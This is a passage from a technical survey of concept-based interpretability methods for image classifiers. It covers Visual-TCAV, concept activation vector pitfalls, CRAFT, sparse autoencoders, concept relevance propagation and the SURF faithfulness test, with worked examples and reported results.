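TCAV gives one number for a whole class. It doesn't explain a single prediction, locate the concept or measure how much the concept contributes. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) extends TCAV to do all three for convolutional networks. Each channel in such a network has its own grid of activations, and these channels are the units that Network Dissection tries to name.

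Their concept vector is the average activation for the concept's examples minus the average for random pictures. They average this vector over all positions to get one weight per channel. To make a concept map for a new picture, they multiply each channel's activation at each position by its weight, add the results and set negative totals to zero. They rescale the map so that 0 corresponds to a typical random picture and 1 to a typical example of the concept.

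The map doesn't depend on the class. For the class, De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that raises the layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the class score. They keep the positive contributions, rescale them and combine them with the map:

$$a=\sum_{x,y} M(x,y)\sum_i p_i\,G_i(x,y)$$

Here *M* is the concept map, *G*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the contribution of channel *i* at position (*x*, *y*), and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the channel's weight for the concept, with negative weights set to zero and the largest scaled to 1.

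The channel weights allow two concepts in the same place to have different attributions. Suppose a golf ball occupies one position, where both "dimples" and "spherical" have a map value of 1. Two channels are active there, contributing 0.5 and 0.1 to the class "golf ball".

| Concept | Channel weights | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dimples | 1 and 0.2 | 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52 |
| Spherical | 0.2 and 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.20 |

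Hiding the ball would remove both properties together and give a single value. The concept attributions separate them, but they add up to 0.72, although the two channels contributed only 0.6. De Santis and colleagues therefore warn users not to add attributions across concepts. For the same reason, a user can't subtract the named concepts' attributions from the total to see how much is missing.

In one of their examples, a classifier labelled an ox a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the raw "dalmatian" score.

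De Santis and colleagues tested the method on networks that could learn to recognise a tag instead of an object. They added small coloured tags at random positions, with a "Z" for zebras, a "T" for taxis and a "C" for cucumbers, and trained five networks with tags on 0% to 100% of the pictures. They then measured accuracy on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class, which a network would misclassify if it relied on the tags. The attributions for tags and objects largely followed the accuracies. TCAV scores were high for both in all the networks trained with tags, even where the accuracies showed that one mattered much more than the other. TCAV misses this difference because it ignores the size of the derivative.

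In another comparison, GPT-5 used explanations of 60 pictures for two of the networks to judge whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. This comparison is less convincing because Visual-TCAV provided a separate map and number for each named concept, while the other methods provided one unlabelled heat map, which made the question much easier to answer with Visual-TCAV.

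The researchers also removed the part of the activations that lay along a concept vector and then gradually restored it. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, restoring the concept with the highest attribution raised the raw class score by 4.23 on average over the process, compared with 0.49 and 0.02 for the second and third concepts. The ranking therefore matches how much these directions affect the class score. Since the same vector defines both the concept and what is removed, the test cannot show whether the direction represents the concept it is named after.

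### When the concept has no place

Visual-TCAV multiplies everything by the concept map, so a concept with an empty map gets an attribution of zero whatever its role in the prediction. In the tag experiment, for example, the network trained only on tagged pictures had learned to recognise "T" and "C" but not "Z". It labelled any picture without a "T" or a "C" a zebra, whether or not there was a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero, but its explanation left out the actual reason for the prediction, which was the absence of the other two tags. That reason became clear from how the network classified pictures without them.

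A user could define the absence of tags by example, with untagged pictures as the concept and tagged ones as the contrast. The concept vector would point away from the tags. TCAV can use such a vector because it needs no map and takes negative numbers into account. If moving away from "T" raises the "zebra" score, the derivative along the vector is positive. Visual-TCAV would probably miss the absence, because it sets negative weights and contributions to zero. It also measures contributions from a starting point where all activations are zero, and the tags are absent there too.

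Other concepts with no specific location in the picture may produce a map that looks reasonable. A map for "rainy" could appropriately cover most of the picture. A map for "three people" would probably highlight the people, because channels that respond to people are more active in the examples than in random pictures. The attribution would then include evidence from the people themselves, as a segment score does. Comparing groups of three with groups of two and four would give a better vector, but the map might still highlight the people.

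The maps are also less reliable for vision transformers. These networks exchange information between patches, so the activations for one patch can contain information from other parts of the image. De Santis and colleagues therefore leave transformers for future work.

### Vectors for danger, freedom and fear

The most direct test of concepts without a clear image region is *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026). They selected stock photographs for 20 abstract concepts by the keywords people had attached to them, and contrasted each concept with its opposite, such as danger with safety, freedom with captivity, and justice with injustice. They also tested objects, visual styles and emotions.

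For each concept, they averaged the difference in activations over 100 pairs of pictures. They then added this full average difference, rather than a tiny step as in TCAV, to one layer at a time while a vision-language model described a different picture. GPT-4o judged whether the concept now appeared in the description. The table gives averages for six models. The success rate is for the best layer. Evenness is 0 if all the success comes from one layer and 1 if every layer works equally well.

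| Kind of concept | Contrast | Success rate | Evenness across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | The same picture with the object removed | 0.587 | 0.071 |
| Visual styles | The same picture in its original style | 0.257 | 0.338 |
| Emotions | Pictures that express contentment | 0.754 | 0.341 |
| Abstract concepts | Pictures with the opposite keyword | 0.253 | 0.429 |

Emotions had the highest success rate, even though the emotion pictures include landscapes and whole scenes as well as faces, so a concept without a clear region is not necessarily hard to find this way. Abstract concepts did about as badly as styles, even though people can easily see styles. The way the pictures were paired may explain some of the gap between objects and abstract concepts, because an object's two pictures differ in little besides the object, while a photograph of freedom and one of captivity may differ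 in almost everything. But the pairing can't explain all of the results, because the emotion pictures were not matched either.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models store objects in particular layers and spread abstract concepts across the network. The evenness figures in the table support this, but when they measured how much the vector raised the raw score of the concept's name, evenness was nearly the same for objects (0.932) and abstract concepts (0.942). It is therefore uncertain whether models store the two differently.

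When the researchers added an abstract concept's vector to pictures without that concept, the raw score of the concept's name rose by 78% to 88% of the amount that real pictures of the concept produced, depending on the model. But each vector contains every average difference between the pictures with the concept and those without it. If most photographs of danger contained a knife, a vector that stood largely for knives could reproduce much of the effect. GPT-4o also accepted words closely related to the concept, so a description that only added a weapon might count as a success for "danger".

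A test with geometry diagrams had better contrasts, because each pair showed the same figure with and without extra construction lines. Adding the resulting vector raised the scores of words for relations, such as "parallel" and "perpendicular", but not of words for actions, such as "connect" and "extend". It also did not significantly improve the models' answers to geometry problems. The models seem to represent the relations without using them to solve the problems, so finding a concept in a layer is not enough to show that a model uses it.

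All these experiments concern generated text, not a classifier's score. Deng and colleagues also caution that a single direction may not fully capture highly abstract concepts. To explain a prediction of "dangerous", a researcher would have to add the danger vector and record the score for that class, and preferably repeat the test with a vector for harmless knives as a control.

### When examples of danger represent knives

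A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the examples from the contrast pictures, which may not be what the user had in mind. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures most similar to the vector showed pinstripes, probably because the people in the examples wore suits. Sorting new pictures is an easy check on a vector. A vector for danger would fail if it ranked safely stored knives above crumbling cliffs.

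The researcher's judgement matters more for abstract concepts. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti point out that there were no picture collections made specifically for classifying abstract concepts, so a researcher usually has to choose the examples. Two researchers who disagree about what counts as danger would then test different concepts under the same name.

Better contrast pictures can solve part of the problem. Suppose a layer has one activation for knives and another for risk to a person. The average activations are (1, 1) for pictures of dangerous knives, (0, 0) for random pictures and (1, 0) for pictures of safely stored knives. The classifier's "dangerous" score depends only on the knife activation, with a gradient of (0.5, 0).

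| Contrast pictures | Concept vector, scaled to length 1 | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.35 |
| Safely stored knives | (0, 1) | 0 |

The classifier appears to be sensitive to danger when the contrast pictures are random, but when they show stored knives, the derivative is zero, which is correct. Kim and colleagues call a vector that contrasts related concepts a relative concept activation vector, and they used such vectors in many experiments. If the layer contains no information about risk, a linear classifier won't separate the two sets of knives in new pictures. The user should then conclude that the layer has no vector to test, rather than interpret the direction that training produced.

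Adding more examples does not help. De Santis and colleagues found that cutting the examples of stripes from 120 to 30, or of steeples from 75 to 30, changed the average attribution by less than 0.01. Mixing 30 unrelated pictures into 30 examples raised the average attribution only slightly. Random mistakes largely average out, but more examples do not remove a feature they all share, such as a knife in every picture of danger.

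Changing the source of the examples is more informative. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) does this for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It builds separate vectors from seven sources, including written stories, photographs of real faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. It subtracts the average for all six emotions from each emotion's average, which removes much of what they share, such as the presence of a face. It also removes directions found in neutral material. If the fear vectors from faces and from scenes point the same way, wide eyes alone can't explain them.

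The same comparison for danger could use kitchens, roads and cliffs. Agreement would be good evidence that the vector represents more than knives. But a user can't assume the vectors will agree, because Ramaswamy and colleagues' vectors for the same word varied so much between picture collections.

### Related concepts with overlapping vectors

Even with good examples, two concepts may have similar vectors if the explained model learned them together. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. When every colour was equally likely for every shape, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not similar. When only triangles could be red, the vectors were slightly similar, and when all triangles were red and nothing else was, the vectors were almost the same.

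The researchers then tested the class "striped triangles", which is defined by texture and shape, not colour. In the version where only triangles could be red, TCAV gave "red" a high score. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have used red. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because if red also guaranteed a triangle in the test pictures, the network could have used red as extra evidence without making any mistakes.

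Concepts that exclude each other can overlap too. The vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so a high score for "red" could partly mean that the absence of blue matters.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting their scores. If "danger" and "knife" have nearly the same vector, the user can attribute the effect only to the pair. That attribution may describe the classifier accurately, because if its training images never showed one without the other, nothing in training required it to distinguish them.

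A skin cancer example shows that this check can overturn results that look sound. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built vectors for features that dermatologists look for. The linear classifiers behind the vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate when the contrast pictures were random, and 60% to 75% accurate when they showed lesions without the feature. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect.

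The vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the vector for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. Both came from a contrast with lesions that had no such structures, so both may have represented only visible blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors gives meaningful scores. Contrasting regular structures directly with irregular ones would at least target the difference between them.

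### Different layers and positions

The result of a TCAV test can also depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although linear classifiers could detect the shapes in every layer with more than 93% accuracy. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer but appeared to make no difference in the earlier layers.

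Nicolson and colleagues show mathematically that adding a fixed vector in one layer has the same effect as adding a fixed vector in a later layer only if the function between the two layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector. A trained network is unlikely to have this form. Vectors with the same name in two layers therefore represent somewhat different versions of the concept.

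To measure how often this matters, they use

$$\bigl|\,2\,(q-0.5)\,\bigr|$$

where *q* is the share of layers in which the concept scores above the random baseline. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. If three out of four layers are above the baseline, it is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so layers usually agree. But 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. Testing several layers is a sensible precaution, and if they disagree, the user should report that instead of choosing the layer with the most convincing score.

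Position matters because a convolutional layer has separate activations for each part of the picture. If all the examples show stripes on the left, the concept vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues confirmed this with the class "striped triangles on the left". Vectors built from stripes or triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those built from examples on the right often did no better than random vectors. A user whose examples all had stripes on the right could wrongly conclude that stripes didn't matter.

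Plotting the vector's size at each position reveals such a bias, and flipping some examples can reduce it. In the skin pictures, the vector for dark borders was concentrated along the top edge. Flipping the examples made the linear classifier more accurate but hardly changed where the vector was concentrated, so the network itself may treat the edges differently.

Visual-TCAV avoids this dependence by averaging the vector over positions, but some concepts involve position. Pictures with a cup to the left of a plate and pictures with the cup to its right may have the same average activation in every channel. The difference between their averaged vectors would then be zero. TCAV's full vector can keep the arrangement. However, if every example has the cup at the left edge and the plate at the right, the vector may represent those two positions instead of the relation. The examples should therefore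 show the pair in many parts of the picture, with the cup always to the left of the plate.

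## Discovering concepts in hidden layers without segments

To build a concept vector, a user has to think of the concept and find pictures of it. Some methods avoid both steps by recording the explained model's activations for many pictures and looking for recurring patterns. Nobody has to outline anything or supply a list of words, so a pattern could represent snow, a type of fur, dim light or something that has no name.

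An explanation based on such a pattern depends on three separate claims: the pattern exists in the layer, its name describes it correctly, and the model uses it for the prediction. The name can be wrong, as when a pattern that represents knives is called "danger". A model can also contain a pattern without using it, as in Deng and colleagues' geometry test.

### CRAFT

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave the label "shovel" to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues trace this mistake to two concepts, dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. The network apparently found ski trousers in the astronaut's suit. A heat map of segments could have highlighted the legs of the suit, but it could not have shown that the network treated them as ski trousers.

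CRAFT finds its concepts as follows.

1. Collect pictures that the explained model assigns to one class, including those it assigns wrongly.
2. Cut random rectangular crops from them and enlarge each crop to the model's input size.
3. Run the crops through the model and record the activations in one hidden layer. In a convolutional network, average each channel over all positions. Each crop gives one row of a matrix *A*.
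4. Find two smaller matrices, *U* and *W*, whose product is as close as possible to *A*.
5. For each concept, look at the crops that contain the most of it, and decide what they have in common.

The fourth step is non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$A\approx UW,\qquad U\ge 0,\quad W\ge 0$$

Each row of *W* is a concept vector, a pattern of activations that recurs across crops. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose a layer has three activations and *W* contains the patterns (1, 0, 2) for dirt and (0, 3, 1) for ski trousers. A crop with 2 units of dirt and 1 of trousers then has activations of 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 5).

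Neither matrix can contain negative numbers, so concepts can add to each other but not cancel out. Fel and colleagues argue that this constraint gives simpler concepts and uses fewer of them per picture. The constraint also limits the method to layers without negative activations, which rules out many layers of vision transformers.

ACE puts each segment in a single cluster, whereas a crop in CRAFT can contain several concepts. Crops also need no grey filling, and the training data of modern classifiers usually includes crops. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found the engine and the blade, but also heads, jeans, vegetation and tree trunks. CRAFT has no filter like ConEx's, which would probably have removed the vegetation.

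When a concept mixes several things, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and factorise their activations in an earlier layer, where those things may still be separate. Fel and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out of five crops. With these finer concepts, accuracy rose from 70% to 75% among 36 machine-learning experts and from 61% to 67% among 37 other people. Only the second increase was statistically significant.

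### Importance scores and heat maps in CRAFT

To measure whether the model uses a concept, CRAFT varies the amounts in *U*. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number *m* between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from *U* and *W*, and runs the rest of the model to get a class score *Y*. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\text{every }m\text{ except }m_i)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

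The numerator is the average variation that remains when only concept *i* changes, so the index includes the concept's effects in combination with others. The table compares the index with the Shapley value for showing or hiding each concept completely, using two invented classifiers with two concepts each.

| | Classifier that adds | Classifier that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Score | (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2 | *m*₁ × *m*₂ |
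| Sobol index of each concept | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sum of the two indices | 1 | 1.14 |
| Shapley value of each concept | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the indices sum to more than 1, the concepts work in combination, which the Shapley values do not reveal. But a variance has no sign, so the index cannot show whether a concept raised or lowered the class score.

To make a heat map, CRAFT keeps *W* fixed and finds the amount of each concept that best reproduces a new picture's activations. It then applies an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to the amount of one concept instead of the class score. The resulting map shows where the model found that concept, such as ski trousers. Because the amounts come from a fitting procedure and not from a formula, Fel and colleagues had to derive how the best fit changes when the activations change.

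They tested the explanations by having people study a classifier's predictions and then predict its output for new pictures. This tests more than whether the explanations seem plausible. The table gives average accuracy over three sessions, in per cent.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
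| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

CRAFT helped most with the huskies and wolves, where the classifier was biased. Without its heat maps, it helped less on this task, but still more than Grad-CAM. For the foxes, which Fel and colleagues chose as a case of complex errors, no method did better than giving people no explanation.

Cropping removes the need for outlines but still favours concepts that fit inside a crop. Fel and colleagues use crops specifically to find concepts "within a localized context". Snow, fog and dim light pose no difficulty because they can fill a crop, but relations between distant things do. If two people stand half a picture apart and each crop covers a third of the picture's width, no crop contains both of them. The factorisation can then find a concept for a person but has no examples of the pair to work from. Larger crops would include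 the pair, but also more of the rest of the picture.

CRAFT also loses differences in size because it enlarges the crops, as ACE does. It loses information about how things are arranged because it averages over positions, as Visual-TCAV does.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT typically extracts about 25 concepts from one class. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from pictures of all kinds, and describes each set of activations with only a few of them. There are usually more features than units in the layer, which is useful because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

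Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, use a common form of the method. An encoder turns the activations *a* into feature strengths *z*, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of *a*:

$$z=\max(0,\;W_E^{\top}a),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}z$$

The encoder multiplies the activations by its weights, adds the results for each feature and replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make this loss small:

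$$L=\|\hat a-a\|^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$$

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder avoids features it can do without. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and less accurate reconstructions. Training needs no labels, because the correct output is the input.

For example, a layer might have two activations, with values of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder might have three features.

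| Feature | Encoder weights | Total | Strength | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−2, 1) | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.75) | 1.8 + 3 = 4.8 | 4.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). It misses the original by 0.12 and 0.16, so the squared error is 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 and the loss is 0.52. Strengths of 3 for A and 4 for B would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.7. The description with one feature has the lower loss, even though it is slightly wrong.

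If feature C responds whenever an animal is asleep, it captures a pattern that neither activation shows alone. But the loss rewards only short, accurate descriptions, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee features that people can interpret. Their autoencoder still produced features that they could name "asleep" and "smiling". Pictures that strongly activated "asleep" showed several species, so the feature cannot represent only the appearance of one animal.

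### Features that are active away from the object

In a larger study, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found features that a segment of the object would miss completely. They trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures. The transformer has 768 activations for each of a picture's 256 patches, and the autoencoder describes each patch with about eight of its 32,000 features. The reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

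Fel and colleagues then examined which features mattered for three tasks. For classification, they trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's activations and multiplied each feature's average strength by its weight in the classifier. Some of the important features were what they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in a picture except on the object. They describe these as learned negations.

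Suppose a rabbit covers 60 of the 256 patches and an "Elsewhere" feature is active on the other 196. The feature does not overlap a mask of the rabbit, so Network Dissection would not match it with "rabbit", and might label it "grass" if the rabbit is usually on a lawn. Neither label would show that the feature depends on where the rabbit is not.

Such a feature can help with classification only if it responds differently when the picture has no rabbit. This is possible in a transformer, where a patch of grass can carry information about a rabbit elsewhere. A heat map of the feature would highlight the grass, although the information came from the rabbit.

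A user can't tell such a feature from an ordinary grass detector by the heat map alone. The user could test it with two edited pictures, one with the rabbit on a carpet and one with the lawn but no rabbit. A grass detector should respond only to the lawn, while a feature for "not the rabbit, but there is one nearby" should respond only to the carpet.

"Elsewhere" features mark the patches around an object that is present, so they differ somewhat from the absence in "empty street", where there are no people anywhere. They still show that a network can represent a kind of negation with active features, which a method that only looks for objects would not find.

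Other features in the study have no natural place in the image. DINOv2 processes extra slots, called registers, alongside the image patches, but they don't belong to any patch. Some features specific to registers respond to motion blur or the lighting of the whole scene. A user could not locate these features by enlarging an activation grid, because registers have no position in the grid.

Fel and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that concepts are best described as separate directions. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can produce different features each time they are trained, so the researchers required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Even then, the learned directions were more closely related than independent concepts would be expected to be. The researchers propose that a patch combines positions within several groups of examples, such as a rabbit among animals,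 brown among colours and fluffy among textures. If so, a concept may correspond to a region of the activation space, which a single direction would describe only roughly.

### Following a prediction through chosen units

The importance scores in *Into the Rabbit Hull* are for a linear classifier that the researchers added to DINOv2. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is a method for examining how an existing classifier uses its hidden units. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) developed CRP from a method that passes a class score back through a network to the pixels.

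At each step, a unit divides its share of the score, its relevance, among the units that feed into it. Each of these receives a part in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here *R*<sub>j</sub> is the relevance of unit *j*, *z*<sub>ij</sub> is the activation of unit *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to *j*, and *z*<sub>j</sub> is the sum of *z*<sub>ij</sub> over all inputs *i*. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 0.45 and 0.15.

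CRP adds the option to trace relevance through chosen units. To see the role of fur in a prediction of "dog", a user keeps only the relevance that passes through the unit for fur and sets the rest in that layer to zero. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a heat map for fur, and its total is fur's contribution to the class score. Two properties of the same region can therefore have separate maps and totals, as in Visual-TCAV, but CRP doesn't need example pictures of either property.

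Achtibat and colleagues interpret a unit by looking at the pictures in which it is most relevant to a prediction. It is more common to use the pictures in which the unit is most active, but a unit can be strongly active without supporting the class. In one network, four units all responded to buttons on laptops and remote controls. Two units for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a unit for keyboard keys did the reverse. Looking only at activations would not have revealed this difference.

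In a picture of a northern flicker, a type of bird, an ordinary heat map highlighted mainly the head. CRP attributed the prediction to several units, which the researchers interpreted as dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes. The dotted texture was the most relevant. Achtibat and colleagues also use superpixels to show which unit is most relevant in each part of a picture. These segments affect only the summary, because the relevance scores are computed before the segments are drawn.

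Using CRP, Achtibat and colleagues also found a watermark that nobody had listed as a concept in advance. A classifier's heat map for a picture of a safe highlighted a band across the middle that contained faint lettering. The units involved responded to thin white strokes. The researchers set the 20 most relevant units to zero, one after another, and found that these units helped the classifier recognise the safe but were not essential. One of them also responded to similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and screws, and to pumas' whiskers and the threads of spiders' webs, so "watermark" would be too narrow a name for it. Removing that unit could make the classifier worse at recognising pumas.

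### What people learned from CRP

In a user study, participants had to decide whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier. Achtibat and colleagues had trained one classifier that used the border and another that did not, so they knew the right answers. Each method had its own group of 25 participants.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
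|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants with integrated gradients did little better than guessing, but were slightly more confident than those with CRP. They rated their explanations among the clearest, while CRP's were rated the least clear. Asking participants only for their opinions would have led to the wrong conclusion. However, the border was an easy target because it was visible and participants knew what to look for.

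Some units are harder to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues warn that a unit's example pictures may be "too abstract to be palpable with human intuition", since a network need not divide the world into the same categories as people. This is a different sense of "abstract" from the one that applies to danger, a familiar idea that is hard to outline. Such a unit may have a clear heat map in every picture and still correspond to no familiar idea.

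### When a feature is silent

CRP, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders can all fail to show that a classifier relies on something being absent. Suppose a classifier has one feature for streets and another for people, and computes its "empty street" score by subtracting the person feature from the street feature, with a minimum of 0. In a picture of an empty street, the street feature is 1 and the person feature is 0.

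| Change in the hidden layer | Street | Person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the street feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the person feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the person feature | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier depends on the absence of people, but removing the person feature changes nothing because its value is already zero. CRAFT multiplies amounts by random numbers, which leaves a zero unchanged. CRP divides relevance in proportion to contributions, so a unit that contributes nothing receives no relevance. In this picture, both methods would explain the classification entirely by the street.

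Adding the person feature to the model's activations reveals the dependence. Deng and colleagues added concept vectors to a model's activations in this way, and a user could do the same with features from an autoencoder. But with 32,000 features, the user would need a reason to try the one for people. As with segments, pictures of streets with pedestrians would provide that reason.

The "Elsewhere" features are easier to detect because the network represents a negation with an active feature. Whether these methods can find an absence therefore depends on how the network represents it.

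### Names from CLIP's vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder's features are numbered but not named. Naming them by looking at pictures takes time and depends on the viewer's interpretation. Rao and colleagues automated the naming for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on CLIP's picture activations. They then named each feature by choosing, from the 20,000 most common English words, the one whose numbers were most similar to the feature's decoder direction.

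The names still depend on a vocabulary, although the features do not. Rao and colleagues found two features named "bridge". When they added more specific phrases to the vocabulary, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds. The features and the pictures that activated them stayed the same. Someone who saw only the name "lisbon" might think CLIP had recognised the city.

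A list of single words also has no entry for "two people facing each other" or "a street with nobody in it". A feature for either would get the nearest available word as its label, perhaps "conversation" or "street". Adding phrases to the list can help, but only if someone thinks of them and CLIP represents their meaning well.

To check the names, Rao and colleagues ran an internal survey and received 22 responses. It covered 15 features from the autoencoder and, for comparison, 9 of CLIP's original units. For each one, participants saw 12 pictures that strongly activated it and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the pictures shared an understandable concept and whether the name described that concept. The autoencoder's features were generally more consistent than the original units, and their names were more accurate.

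Consistency fell as the match between a feature and its name became weaker. Rao and colleagues conclude that some features may not correspond to any concept people understand. The survey included only five features at each of three levels of similarity, so it gives a poor estimate of how common such features are. It is also likely to undervalue some abstract features. If 12 pictures share a relation between objects but no object or colour, participants may not notice what the pictures have in common.

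Even a good name may describe only part of what a feature responds to. Rao and colleagues mention a feature named "plane" that was active for an airport terminal. CLIP had probably learned to associate the two, and the autoencoder reproduced the association.

### Changing the named features

Rao and colleagues also built classifiers that use only the named features. On ImageNet, such a classifier was 72.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for one that used CLIP's activations directly, so the features kept nearly all the information this task needed.

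They then tested whether the names were good enough to correct a biased classifier. In its training pictures, every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water, but the test pictures also included the opposite combinations. The classifier used five features for each class, and the researchers sorted these by name into bird features, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and others, such as "forest" and "beach". The table gives the percentage accuracy with all the features and with each group alone.

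| Test pictures | All features | Bird features only | Other features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Landbird on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

Removing the features changed the predictions, which is direct evidence that the classifier uses them. The results also support the features' names, because features named after birds helped when the background was misleading, while the others made the classifier follow the background.

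But the names were not completely accurate. With only bird features, the classifier recognised 91.4% of waterbirds on water and 71.3% of those on land. If "gull" and "ducks" represented only birds, the background should have made little difference. These features probably respond partly to water, which would make sense if most of CLIP's training pictures of gulls were taken at the coast.

The experiment has an advantage over explaining an existing model because its classifier can use only the named features. An ordinary classifier can use anything in its activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

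### How much of the output the concepts explain

If a set of concepts explains a classifier, a user should be able to calculate its output from them. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this idea into a test called SURF. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance for a class and adds the results:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

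Here *c*<sub>i,k</sub> is the amount of concept *k* in the picture, α<sub>i,k</sub> is its importance for class *i*, and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated class score. SURF compares these estimates with the model's real scores for every class, before and after converting them to probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the concepts give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

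Kumar and Ahuja prefer this calculation to removing concepts and watching the score fall, which is how Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can create activations that no real picture would produce, the same problems that grey patches cause in pictures. Kumar and Ahuja also object to tests that convert concepts back into activations and run the original model on them, because a reader of the explanation can't do that calculation.

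To check their test, SURF, they applied it to three explanations of a ResNet-50 that they had trained further on the Caltech-101 collection of object pictures. The first explanation used the weights of the model's final layer as concepts and importance scores, so it was perfect by design. The second had random importance scores, and the third had random concepts as well. They compared SURF with tests from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, which measure how often the concepts lead to the same top class as the model.

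| Explanation | SURF, probability error | ICE's test, same top class | ConceptSHAP's test, same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importance scores | 0.862 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random concepts and scores | 0.883 | 3.3% | 97.6% |

ICE's test did not detect the random importance scores because the test never uses importance scores. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small network to turn the concepts back into activations, and one version of the test gave its best score when the concepts were random. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly.

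Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts for each class. The table shows five of these methods. The last column shows how well the concepts reproduce the order of all the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Order of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
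| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
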